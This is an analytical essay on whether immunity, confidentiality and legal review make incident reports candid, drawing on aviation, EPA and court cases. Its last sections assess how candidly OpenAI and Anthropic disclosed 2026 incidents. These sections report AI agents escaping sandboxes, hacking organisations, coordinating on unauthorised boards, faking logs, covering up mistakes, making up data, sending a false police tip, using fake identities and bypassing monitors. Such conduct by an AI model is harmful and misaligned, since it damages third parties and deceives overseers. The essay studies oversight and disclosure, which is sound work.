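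In September 2025, current and former Meta employees gave Congress documents about the company's research on young people using its virtual reality products. They alleged that Meta's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked studies of harm to children. Two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified before a Senate subcommittee. Sattizahn said a manager had ordered the deletion of a recording in which a teenager in Germany described adults making sexual advances to his younger brother in virtual reality.

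According to the documents, Meta changed its rules for sensitive research about six weeks after Frances Haugen, an employee, leaked its internal studies in 2021. Researchers received two suggestions for limiting the risk: involve lawyers, so that privilege would protect their work, or describe their findings more vaguely and avoid terms such as "illegal".

Meta denied the allegations and said its critics had combined a few examples into a false story. It said it had approved nearly 180 virtual reality studies since the start of 2022, on subjects including young people's safety. It also said privacy law required it to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. That law could be a good reason to delete a recording, but it would not stop a researcher from keeping an anonymous note of what the family said.

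A court examined similar claims about Meta's research on teenagers in a lawsuit that the District of Columbia's attorney general brought over harm to young users. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams ruled that Meta could not use attorney-client privilege to withhold certain messages between its lawyers and researchers. Privilege does not protect advice that a client uses to further a crime or fraud, and Williams found enough evidence that lawyers had advised researchers to remove or limit findings to reduce the company's liability. Meta replied that these were ordinary legal discussions and that nobody had destroyed any findings. Williams did not rule on whether Meta had broken the law.

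The timing of the new rules suggests that the leak and the resulting publicity prompted them. The advice about privilege is aimed at lawsuits, which Meta had reason to worry about. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) reports that a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction in March 2026, with about two thousand similar lawsuits waiting.

Meta is also alleged to have discouraged researchers from collecting evidence that children under 13 were using its headsets. Fear of the government is the best explanation for this. American privacy law puts extra duties on a company that actually knows it is collecting data from a child under 13, so a company can benefit from not knowing. Some of the plaintiffs Meta feared were also government officials, as in the Washington case.

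### The case for legal review

Early accounts of an accident are often wrong, and a lawyer who asks how the writer knows something can prevent a false statement. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues about a breach in which hackers had taken over the computer of the company's head of IT. The chief executive immediately concluded that they had got in through it, but timestamps later showed that the attack had begun earlier. If the company had reported this theory, it might have misled its regulator and embarrassed an innocent employee.

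Legal review also protects people outside the company, because a frank draft may contain a patient's name, an unproven accusation against a supplier, or enough detail for someone else to repeat an attack.

Attorney-client privilege can help a company find out what happened. In the 1970s the drug company Upjohn learned that one of its subsidiaries had paid foreign officials. Its general counsel sent managers a confidential questionnaire, and the company voluntarily told the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) about the payments. The IRS then demanded the managers' answers. In 1981 the Supreme Court ruled that Upjohn could withhold them. It reasoned that employees at any level might have information a lawyer needs, and that a company would be less likely to collect that information if the government could read every answer. The IRS could still question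 the managers itself.

In that case, privilege protected what staff told a lawyer while the state learned the main facts. Telling an expert not to write anything down is harder to defend, because then even the company has no full account. The Capital One ruling made this practice more common by weakening the protection for written reports. The court gave the plaintiffs a useful document, and many lawyers responded by making sure there would be no such document for later plaintiffs to request.

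AI developers face the same choice. McGregor, who founded a public database of AI incidents, warns that plaintiffs may be able to obtain any record a company keeps of harms its AI has caused. He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to liability. This could make products safer while revealing little to outsiders. For example, an official who read the requirement "agents must not be able to edit their own logs" would not learn that an agent had already done it.

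Insurers might push companies to write more down. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) suggest that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. But cyber insurers, who could have required such reports, almost never received anything in writing, even though some of their staff wanted the information to help set prices. The insurers usually accepted this because they would also have to pay if a report helped someone sue their customer.

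## Do leniency, immunity and confidentiality make reports more candid?

Lawyers tell clients to put less in writing because an opponent may use the words against them. Governments have often tried to remove that fear by promising not to punish people who report, or by keeping the reports secret. These promises seem to bring in more reports. It is harder to tell whether they make reports franker or bring in reports of the worst failures, because few researchers have compared the reports with an independent record of what happened.

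### Near collisions, 1968 to 1971

In the 1950s the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which then wrote the country's air safety rules, thought it would be futile to require pilots to report near collisions, because in many cases one of the two pilots had broken a rule and obviously would not file a report. It gave pilots official assurances and asked for voluntary reports instead. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the board ended the programme after three years because further reports would only have repeated what it already knew.

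In its circular *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968), the FAA promised to take no action against any pilot, controller or other person involved in a reported near collision, even if the investigation revealed a violation. It also promised to keep the report from the public if the writer asked. The agency believed that fear of enforcement was suppressing reports, and complained that the reports it received often contained little meaningful information.

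The FAA (1969) received 2,230 reports that year. About half described hazardous events. In the rest, the aircraft were more than 500 feet apart, sometimes many miles. Investigators believed that the actual number of hazardous near collisions was at least four times the number reported. By that estimate, complete immunity from the regulator brought in reports of at most a quarter of them. Some pilots may have feared their employers, and others may not have noticed the other aircraft or may not have wanted to fill in the form. Air traffic controllers, who worked for the FAA, filed only five of the reports.

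The agency extended the immunity twice and ended it on 31 December 1971, although the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) still encouraged people to report. According to an official chronology quoted in Get the Flick's blog post *FAA History Lesson* (2007), the agency saw no need to continue because later data had confirmed the findings from 1968.

According to Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980), reports then fell dramatically, and the FAA abandoned the programme because so few came in. But Eisenbraun relied on 1979 testimony to Congress by supporters of immunity, gave no counts, and thought the immunity had lasted about one year instead of four.

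Later figures fit his account, but only loosely. *Aviation Safety*, a briefing for Congress (Moore, 1987), gives FAA counts of 475 near-collision reports for 1983 and 589 for 1984, each roughly a quarter of the 1968 total. The FAA accepted reports in both periods regardless of how far apart the aircraft had been, but by the 1980s air traffic control had changed and pilots had another place to report.

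The count also depended on the FAA's own paperwork. Its first figures for those two years, 286 and 299, left out some field reports that had never reached headquarters and others that inspectors had not investigated. After firing three-quarters of its controllers during a strike in 1981, the agency had often cited a fall in near-collision reports as evidence that flying was still safe. A consumer group then obtained the raw reports from three of the nine regions, and the FAA later admitted that near collisions had been rising since the strike.

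In Parliament, Norman Tebbit asked the British government to suspend disciplinary action for a trial period to find out how many near collisions there were (Hansard, 1971). The minister, Anthony Grant, refused, saying there was no evidence that possible discipline deterred pilots from reporting. Tebbit answered that controllers had told him it did. The trial would have helped show who was right.

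### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a Trans World Airlines jet descended too early on its way to Dulles airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 and again offered immunity, but few people used the programme. The main pilots' union distrusted the agency and wanted a third party to process the reports. According to Eisenbraun, many people in aviation believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out data in the earlier near-collision study.

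In 1976 the FAA therefore arranged for the space agency NASA, which does research on aviation and has no power over pilots' licences, to receive the reports. The new Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) worked like this:

1. A pilot, controller or anyone else sends NASA a form with their name and telephone number on a detachable strip.
2. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. It sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, with the name still attached. It does not check for other violations.
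3. An analyst may call the reporter for more detail. In 1979 NASA wanted to do this for about one report in six.
4. The analyst returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing and removes anything else that could identify the people involved. NASA aimed to do this within 72 hours.
5. NASA enters the anonymous account in a database and warns the FAA about hazards.

Witnesses at the 1979 hearing said that reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over. *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, an early summary of the project, counts 1,464 reports in the first quarter. Since both programmes offered immunity, the main difference was who received the reports. This is fairly good evidence that a promise of leniency achieves little if people don't trust the agency making it. But the pilots' and controllers' organisations, which had opposed the first programme, also urged their members to take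 part in NASA's, and the agencies agreed to leave airlines and aircraft models out of the database. We can't tell from the tenfold increase how much each change contributed.

Some reports were candid. About 70% of the reports in the database contained information about human error, and a NASA official told Congress that people often admitted mistakes they had told nobody else about. One pilot flying at night near Las Vegas wrote that a controller had cleared him down to 3,500 feet. He had to ask at least three times before anyone told him that the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. NASA already had a similar report and alerted the FAA, which then changed its procedures.

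NASA handled the first 17,000 reports without breaking its promise to keep reporters' identities confidential. It still receives the reports, although the FAA helps pay for the system.

### What the immunity covers

A pilot who reports has two protections. A regulation bars the FAA from using the report itself in enforcement, except for information about crimes and accidents. A separate waiver can spare the pilot a penalty if the FAA learns about the violation some other way. The FAA narrowed this waiver considerably in 1979.

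| | Waiver in 1976 | Waiver since 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Who escapes a penalty | Everyone involved in a reported incident | Only those who filed a report themselves |
| Deadline | 5 days, or 15 for the full report if NASA had notice within 5 | 10 days |
| FAA investigation | Stops when the agency learns of a report | Continues, and may end in a recorded violation but no fine or suspension |
| Earlier violations | Make no difference | Remove the protection |

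Suppose a pilot accidentally descends 500 feet below her assigned altitude, and the FAA sees it on radar. The agency can investigate and record a violation, but she can keep her licence if she filed a report within ten days and shows the strip that proves it. According to CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, a training guide, this waiver now applies only if the FAA has found no violation by her in the previous five years. It also excludes deliberate violations, crimes, accidents and events that show a pilot is not competent to fly.

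### Does immunity protect careless pilots?

The narrower waiver was a compromise. In March 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed to abolish the waiver and keep only the anonymity. He argued that pilots were escaping punishment for violations that other people had seen. In 1976 and 1977, the agency completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, and immunity prevented another 116. Bond said at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. His regional directors said they had learned nothing significant from the reports.

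The main case against immunity is that it can protect people who were negligent and fill a database with reports written mainly to obtain that protection. Bond was right that some people abused the system, and its supporters admitted it.

They disputed how much harm this did. NASA's staff examined about 3,300 queries from FAA investigators and found a matching report for only 175. In 21 of those cases, the act was deliberate or otherwise excluded from the waiver, and the investigators had apparently dropped the case by mistake. Congressman John Burton, who chaired the committee overseeing the FAA, added that about 28% of the enforcement actions supposedly lost to immunity had stopped because the FAA did not ask NASA about a report within its own 45-day limit.

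Reporting grew after the FAA narrowed the broad waiver that supporters had called vital. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) describes a rise from about 3,000 reports a year to 32,000. So a regulator can apparently exclude repeat offenders from a waiver and continue to investigate without deterring everyone else from reporting.

A tenfold rise in reports does not mean that ten times as many incidents came to light. Air traffic grew, and Eisenbraun expected several people to file on the same incident because the waiver no longer covered colleagues. The FAA's *Business Rules* state that fewer than 20% of the reports now enter the database. NASA analysts can set trivial reports aside, so extra reports mostly burden staff. Takáts feared a worse problem with suspicious bank transactions, that investigators would be unable to find the serious cases. NASA avoids that problem only while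 someone has time to read every report.

### More reports or more errors?

In *The Impact of Computer Surveillance on Air Safety Reporting*, the sociologist Michal Tamuz (1987) found that voluntary reporting to NASA increased after the FAA began using computers to detect when controllers let aircraft get too close. Kaplow and Shavell's model predicts this for people who expect the regulator to find out anyway. Part of the growth in ASRS reports may therefore be due to better detection, with immunity giving people who expect to be caught a reason to file.

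Controllers later got their own programme, which the FAA ran with their union. They filed far more reports under it than they had before, according to *Partners and Programs* (Rosenkrans, 2012). NASA staff, who received copies, also thought the reports had become more candid and detailed. Their judgment was subjective, but they had read controllers' reports for decades, and it is one of the few assessments of the quality of reports rather than the quantity. It suggests that an independent recipient is not always essential if the people reporting help run the system.

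Reported errors by air traffic controllers rose by 53% between the 2009 and 2010 fiscal years, which the FAA attributed to its new policy of not punishing people who reported. The Transportation Department's inspector general looked at the centres that handle high-altitude traffic, where computers had detected errors automatically for years. Errors there rose by 39% (Jansen, 2013), so the inspector general's office concluded that some of the overall rise was a real increase in errors.

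If actual errors had risen by 39% everywhere, better reporting would account for an increase of only about 10% (1.53 divided by 1.39 is 1.10). This is a rough estimate, because airport towers may have had a different trend. Without the computers, the FAA could have attributed the whole 53% increase to candor.

AVweb's *Sharp Increase In Reported Near Misses* gives totals of 1,895 reported near misses for the year ending in September 2011 and 4,394 for the following year, after the FAA had introduced non-punitive reporting and more automatic detection. The agency pointed out that high-risk incidents had become a smaller share of the total. That would happen if people had begun to report minor events they used to ignore, but it could also happen if minor errors had become more common.

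### Companies that turn themselves in

Leniency may work less well for companies than for pilots. A pilot who reports a mistake can protect her own licence, but a company that reports one may still face a lawsuit, bad publicity or an expensive repair even if the regulator doesn't punish it.

Since 1995 the EPA has reduced penalties for companies that discover, disclose and correct their own violations. Normally, one part of a penalty takes back what the company gained by breaking the rule, and the other depends on how serious the violation was. Suppose a company saved $40,000 by installing a filter late and would owe another $200,000 for the seriousness of the violation. If it found the violation through a systematic audit, disclosed it promptly and corrected it, it would normally pay only the $40,000. If it found the violation by chance but met the other conditions, the second part would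 fall by 75%, and it would pay $90,000 in total.

The policy has exclusions much like those in aviation. A company cannot use it for repeated violations, for serious actual harm, or for something the government was already about to discover.

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared the violations companies disclosed under this policy with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and were more likely to involve a failure to file a required report and less likely to involve actual pollution.

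The policy's rules filtered out the worse violations, though companies may also have hidden some. The policy excludes violations that cause serious harm, and it does not cover those that a company discovers through monitoring the law already requires, which is how many companies learn that a chimney is emitting too much. An agency that offers leniency only for minor failures will mostly hear about minor failures. If it extended the offer to serious failures, it might learn about more of them, but it would also have to forgive people who had caused real damage.

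Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, looked at which facilities used the policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose a violation if they had recently experienced one of several kinds of enforcement, or if the law gave them immunity from prosecution for disclosing. Leniency and pressure therefore both seem to have encouraged disclosure. Inspections may simply have taught managers what counted as a violation, but even then, the EPA would have received fewer disclosures if it had stopped inspecting and relied on goodwill.

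In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that regulators inspected facilities less often after the facilities disclosed a violation, in effect treating disclosure as a sign of good management. The facilities that disclosed went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance, which suggests they weren't just confessing to minor violations to avoid inspections. The improvement in environmental performance is stronger evidence, because a facility that is inspected less often will have fewer violations on record even if it hasn't changed.

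The companies chose whether to disclose, and managers who had already decided to clean up may have been more willing to disclose. The study therefore supports using disclosures to decide where to send inspectors, but it gives weaker evidence that the offer of leniency made companies cleaner. It also doesn't show how fully companies described their violations.

### The toxic-substances amnesty

The EPA's most productive amnesty covered studies that chemical companies should already have submitted under the substantial-risk rule, which DuPont later settled charges of breaking. By the early 1990s, officials suspected that companies were holding many such studies. In 1991 the agency invited companies to search their files and hand over whatever they found. It set fixed penalties of $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for each other study, up to $1 million per company. The ordinary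 maximum was $25,000 for each day of a violation, so in theory a single study withheld for a year could lead to a fine of about $9 million.

*Equal Treatment for Regulatory Science* (Wagner and Michaels, 2004) reports that companies turned over more than 10,000 studies. No other case has as large a count of safety documents that companies withheld until the penalty became predictable.

The cap probably helped a great deal. A company would pay $120,000 for 20 overdue animal studies, but it would reach the $1 million limit at 167 and pay nothing for any beyond that. Without a cap, the companies with the most to disclose would have faced the largest penalties for joining. The cap also gave a company near the limit a reason to send everything, including studies it did not think it had to report, so some of the 10,000 were probably filed as a precaution. Some companies may also have honestly read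 the rule differently from the EPA, as DuPont said it had.

The amnesty's results are also hard to credit to leniency alone, because companies knew they might face the full penalty if they stayed out and the EPA later found a study in their files. DuPont kept quiet about PFOA despite the offer, perhaps because a capped fine could not protect it from lawsuits or clean-up costs.

### What courts assume about secrecy

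Confidentiality is supposed to encourage candor by keeping reports from plaintiffs, competitors and the press, which a promise of lower fines would not do. Many American rules rest on this idea. The FAA's *14 CFR Part 193* (2022), for example, protects from disclosure safety information that airlines and their staff volunteer, such as analyses of flight recorder data. One reason the FAA gave for the rule was that people were reluctant to share such information. Courts have accepted similar arguments, usually without measuring whether secrecy makes anyone more candid.

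The best-known case came from the nuclear industry. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran American nuclear plants set up an institute to study safety problems there. The institute voluntarily gave its reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on condition that the NRC did not publish them. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, requested the reports under the Freedom of Information Act.

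In *Critical Mass v. NRC* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could withhold safety reports that the nuclear industry had given it voluntarily. The majority reasoned that companies would volunteer less if the government published what they volunteered. The commission could have demanded the reports but preferred the industry's cooperation, and the judges deferred to that choice.

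Under the court's earlier test, an agency had to show that publication would probably make such information harder to obtain or cause the company substantial competitive harm. For volunteered information, the 1992 ruling required the agency to show only that the company would not normally publish the document. The court assumed that publication would discourage companies from volunteering information, so agencies no longer had to prove this in each case. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, dissented and would have kept the earlier test.

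The majority may well have been right about the institute's reports. But the people best placed to predict how the industry would react worked in the industry or at the commission, which both wanted the reports kept secret. Nobody compared reports written with and without a promise of secrecy.

The same court endorsed the bank examination privilege that year. The privilege lets banking regulators withhold their examiners' opinions, and some of what banks tell them in response, from people suing a bank. It does not cover purely factual material, and a judge can override it for a good enough reason. The court reasoned that supervision is a continuous and fairly informal conversation, which works only if banks and examiners are candid with each other. It cited no data on what banks tell examiners when they expect plaintiffs to read it.

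Examiners can restrict a bank's business or help to close it, and the privilege does not limit those powers. It protects the bank only from third parties. If the court's assumption is correct, banks will speak frankly to examiners despite those powers, as long as third parties cannot learn what they said, and fear of government leverage is a smaller problem than fear of disclosure. If the examiners' powers already make banks guarded, the privilege mainly makes it harder for investors to learn what went wrong.

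Judges have not always accepted such predictions. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), a university argued that professors would write less honest assessments of their colleagues if investigators of job discrimination could read them. The Supreme Court unanimously ordered the university to hand over the files. The Court accepted that some professors might become less candid but suggested, also without data, that others might support their opinions with specific examples to avoid accusations of bias.

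## How candid have AI developers been so far?

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic told the public that their models had broken into other organisations' computers, covered up mistakes and sent a false tip to the police. No law required them to publish most of this. But outsiders found some of the incidents first, and some of the companies' accounts left out facts that an official would have wanted.

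| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | When it told an authority | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents on a German wiki | 11 May to 2 July | Unclear | EU, by 7 September | Outside researchers, early September |
| Hugging Face breach | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | EU, by 23 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July |
| Breaches during Anthropic's tests | From April | Probably July | EU, before 30 July | Anthropic, 30 July |
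| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | The police, then Anthropic on 9 October |
| Visa forms | May and August | Late September | 8 October | The press and Anthropic, by 9 October |

### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI was testing how well some of its most capable models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking anything and confined them to an environment with almost no connection to the outside. The models got onto the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's August technical report dates the attack to 11 to 13 July.

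Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day, though it probably could not have hidden its part for long. In the statement, quoted by Common Dreams, OpenAI called its findings preliminary and the incident "unprecedented". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had also just disclosed a separate case, in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped a closed environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

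OpenAI also told the European Commission quickly. A spokesman confirmed on 23 July that the Commission had received a notification, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that officials later said both companies had informed them before their incidents became public. Hugging Face had already announced the breach, so in OpenAI's case the officials must have meant that they learned of its responsibility for the attack before the public did. The Commission could not yet punish anyone, because its enforcement powers did not begin until 2 August.

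California officials thought OpenAI did not have to report the breach to them. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. According to KQED, this is because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. That is debatable, because the exclusion covers tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking.

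Snow's comments also came roughly two weeks before the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The faked logs might have brought the breach under the law's deception category. Officials who judge an incident by what the developer has published so far may rule on it before the relevant facts are public.

OpenAI's first account described "a combination of OpenAI models". METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, gave a much fuller picture in late August. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) summarises their findings that about 1,200 agents, or separate running copies, shared an unauthorised message board, about 700 took part in the attack, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages in five days. OpenAI had said the models were looking for the answers to their test, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to work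 out how the test was scored. A company can easily get such things wrong in the first week, and OpenAI had warned that its findings were preliminary.

### Limits on the outside investigators

OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate when no law required it to, but it restricted what they could investigate. According to Mission Local, they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to look into how well its safeguards had worked, how badly its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

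Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, praised their report but said it left open "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it". A prosecutor or plaintiff's lawyer would want to know the same thing, which makes these limits the most suspicious feature of the episode, especially as California's attorney general has opened an investigation. But OpenAI may also have wanted a report within weeks or to keep details of its security private. It did not respond to Mission Local's request for comment.

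METR and Redwood could examine only the last seven days of a 53-day episode on DseWiki, a German website where software developers share notes. In early September, four researchers showed that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had taken over the site. The agents stored results there, passed each other links and answers, and left hints for later agents. Some tried to get around their own restrictions or exploit security flaws in the site. The researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026).

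By 7 September the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki. The Commission's spokesman would not say when the report arrived, which is the most important detail about the filing for judging candor. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported on its own initiative or after the researchers had contacted it or published.

### A report that OpenAI did not file

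OpenAI did not send the Commission a formal report about another incident, involving RubyGems, a public software library. A spokesman told the news site Euractiv that the EU's AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*).

By then the Commission could enforce the rules. OpenAI may have shared information freely while it was safe to do so, then become more careful about creating formal records once it could be fined. But it did file a report on the German wiki, and the AI Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that European law required companies to report the Hugging Face breach but may not require them to report future incidents. OpenAI could honestly have thought that the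 RubyGems incident was not severe enough to report. Its reasons are harder to judge because it has not published them.

### Anthropic's breaches, false tip and visa forms

Nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* quotes the company's defence that it tests a model before release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of". The tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic had wrongly told the models they had no internet access, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid. One model published a malicious software package that 15 computers installed. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth such incident.

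Anthropic began reviewing records of its tests in July, so it probably failed to notice the earliest breaches for about three months. Missing a breach is a failure of monitoring, which is different from knowing about one and keeping quiet. Other companies were also slow to notice. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an independent laboratory's finding that agents were looking for vulnerabilities in public data services as early as March.

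The review then looked at less serious cases and found the visa applications on the State Department's website and the false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had sent to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic told the police nine days after finding the tip. If state laws on AI incidents had required Anthropic to report it, nine days would have met California's 15-day deadline but missed New York's 72-hour deadline.

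News reports disagree about when Anthropic's AI agent submitted the 20 US visa applications. HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* places all 20 in May and August 2026, but PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025. If PJ Media is right, Anthropic overlooked most of the applications for more than a year.

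Anthropic published its report late on Friday 9 October, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*. Companies often release bad news late on Fridays because fewer people will read it, though in this case the police and the press had already revealed the worst examples. The report does not name the agencies and other organisations involved. Anthropic said some of them had asked not to be named, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

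Anthropic wrote that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", while the White House described the same events as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Anthropic was right about the outcome, since the State Department processed none of the forms and no detective read the tip. However, the police website's spam filter stopped the tip, not Anthropic. The reason to report near misses is to show officials what could easily have happened, and the phrase "minimal real-world impact" leaves that out.

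The report also contained facts that made Anthropic look bad. It described the tip as invented and said that models had exploited basic software flaws and bypassed restrictions on public data. Anthropic told the government this only four months after the government had restricted its best models. Anthropic had some reason to disclose it anyway, because it had promised in June to report malicious activity and the State Department might eventually have noticed 20 odd forms on its own website. But a company that was mainly afraid of Washington could have interpreted "malicious activity" narrowly and said nothing.

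### Six incidents, or tens of thousands?

On 16 September, OpenAI published six examples of what it called "unexpected or concerning behavior". Its models had covered up mistakes, made up data and moved files onto the open internet without permission. OpenAI also said that from then on it would investigate and report cases in which its systems act against human intentions, according to Mother Jones.

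Outsiders were unlikely to discover that a model had made up data inside OpenAI, so these six cases are better evidence of candor than the Hugging Face statement, which concerned an attack that the victim had already announced. They do not fit well with the theory that companies report only what others can see. But OpenAI chose the six cases, and readers do not know the full set it chose from.

Later that month, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had bypassed monitors or other safeguards. Its unnamed sources said most of the results were not public and were not known to have caused tangible harm. Lemieux and Abouzeid analysed 18 documented incidents for their study, which would be fewer than one in a thousand if the companies had 20,000 cases.

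The comparison may make the companies look more secretive than they are. Many of the cases come from tests they set up to provoke such behavior, and thousands may be repeats of the same behavior. If the companies sent every case to the government, officials would have too many reports to deal with, as investigators of suspicious bank transactions do. But only the companies can currently say whether the unpublished cases are less significant than the published ones. Lemieux and Abouzeid warn that the public record includes only disclosed incidents, so nobody can use it to estimate how often such incidents happen.

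Tests by an outside body can show how often AI agents misbehave, which a list of six incidents can't. Between 25 and 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute ran agents built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI and deliberately gave them internet access. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). Some created fake identities to persuade a real programmer to accept malicious code. The rate applies only to those tasks and models, but the institute also reported the runs in which nothing went wrong.

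On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also interacted in unanticipated ways with several US government websites, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It did not consider any of this a breach. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Transluce, an outside laboratory, recorded agents that were presumably OpenAI's making a crude, unsuccessful attempt to attack the Department of Education's website. Both accounts can be true, because a failed attack is not a breach, but an official who read only that there had been no breach might not realise that an agent had attempted one.

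Officials outside the United States also have an interest in such reports. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) mentions a report that an OpenAI model had breached Australia's health-system database.

Some companies had said even less. KQED noted in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed that a model had escaped its test environment. Meta soon disclosed a similar case. As in Dye's model of disclosure, outsiders can't tell whether the other developers had no such incidents, didn't look for them, or kept them quiet.

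### Admissions in system cards and risk reports

Developers have made some damaging statements about their own models. In a report on biological risks, Anthropic said it had given earlier models lighter safeguards, aimed mostly at stopping novices from recreating known weapons. For current models, it wrote that "the evidence is no longer certain, and we cannot make that same assurance", as quoted by the radio station WDBO.

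Anthropic made a similar judgment in its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June. It wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create new biological or chemical weapons.

Saying that a model is dangerously capable can also advertise it, and David Sacks had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. Admitting that an earlier assurance no longer holds is riskier for a company, because customers and officials may then ask what else it has wrongly ruled out. But even this admission helps Anthropic a little, because it explains to frustrated biologists why the newer models refuse more of their questions.

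Anthropic released the system card three days before the Commerce Department restricted the two models, so the card can't show whether the restriction made the company more guarded. Finding out would require comparing it with later cards for models of similar ability, to see whether Anthropic describes the same test results in milder terms.

Anthropic also admitted in a draft of its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares, that models may be aware of being tested and that this "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". A model that behaves well because it has recognised the test may behave differently for customers, which casts doubt on reassuring results in any system card. Some of the vague language in system cards is therefore probably accurate, because developers can't honestly claim more certainty than their tests allow.

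Companies can also reveal unwelcome facts where few people will look. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes a case from May 2025. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define the safeguards for its next level of risk before it reached the current one. It later dropped that promise without noting this in the main change history of its safety policy, though the change did appear in a marked-up PDF linked from the same page. Anthropic said it had replaced the 2023 policy and that the current one did define capability thresholds for the next level. That reply is technically defensible, but hardly anyone would have found the change without comparing the documents.

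### How Anthropic describes its risks to investors

On 26 October, Anthropic filed publicly to sell shares. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages list risks, compared with 38 pages in a similar document from SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The length is weak evidence of candor. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks.

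Some of the wording is unusually strong. Anthropic says that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that models might resist being shut down or blackmail people to avoid it. It also warns that AI could advance faster than the company can evaluate and safeguard new models.

The filing also refers to real events. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the filing cites the recent cybersecurity incidents as examples of what can go wrong when models act autonomously. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the filing also describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool to attack roughly 30 targets. In this respect the filing is more candid than the Unisys filing that treated known attacks as hypothetical.

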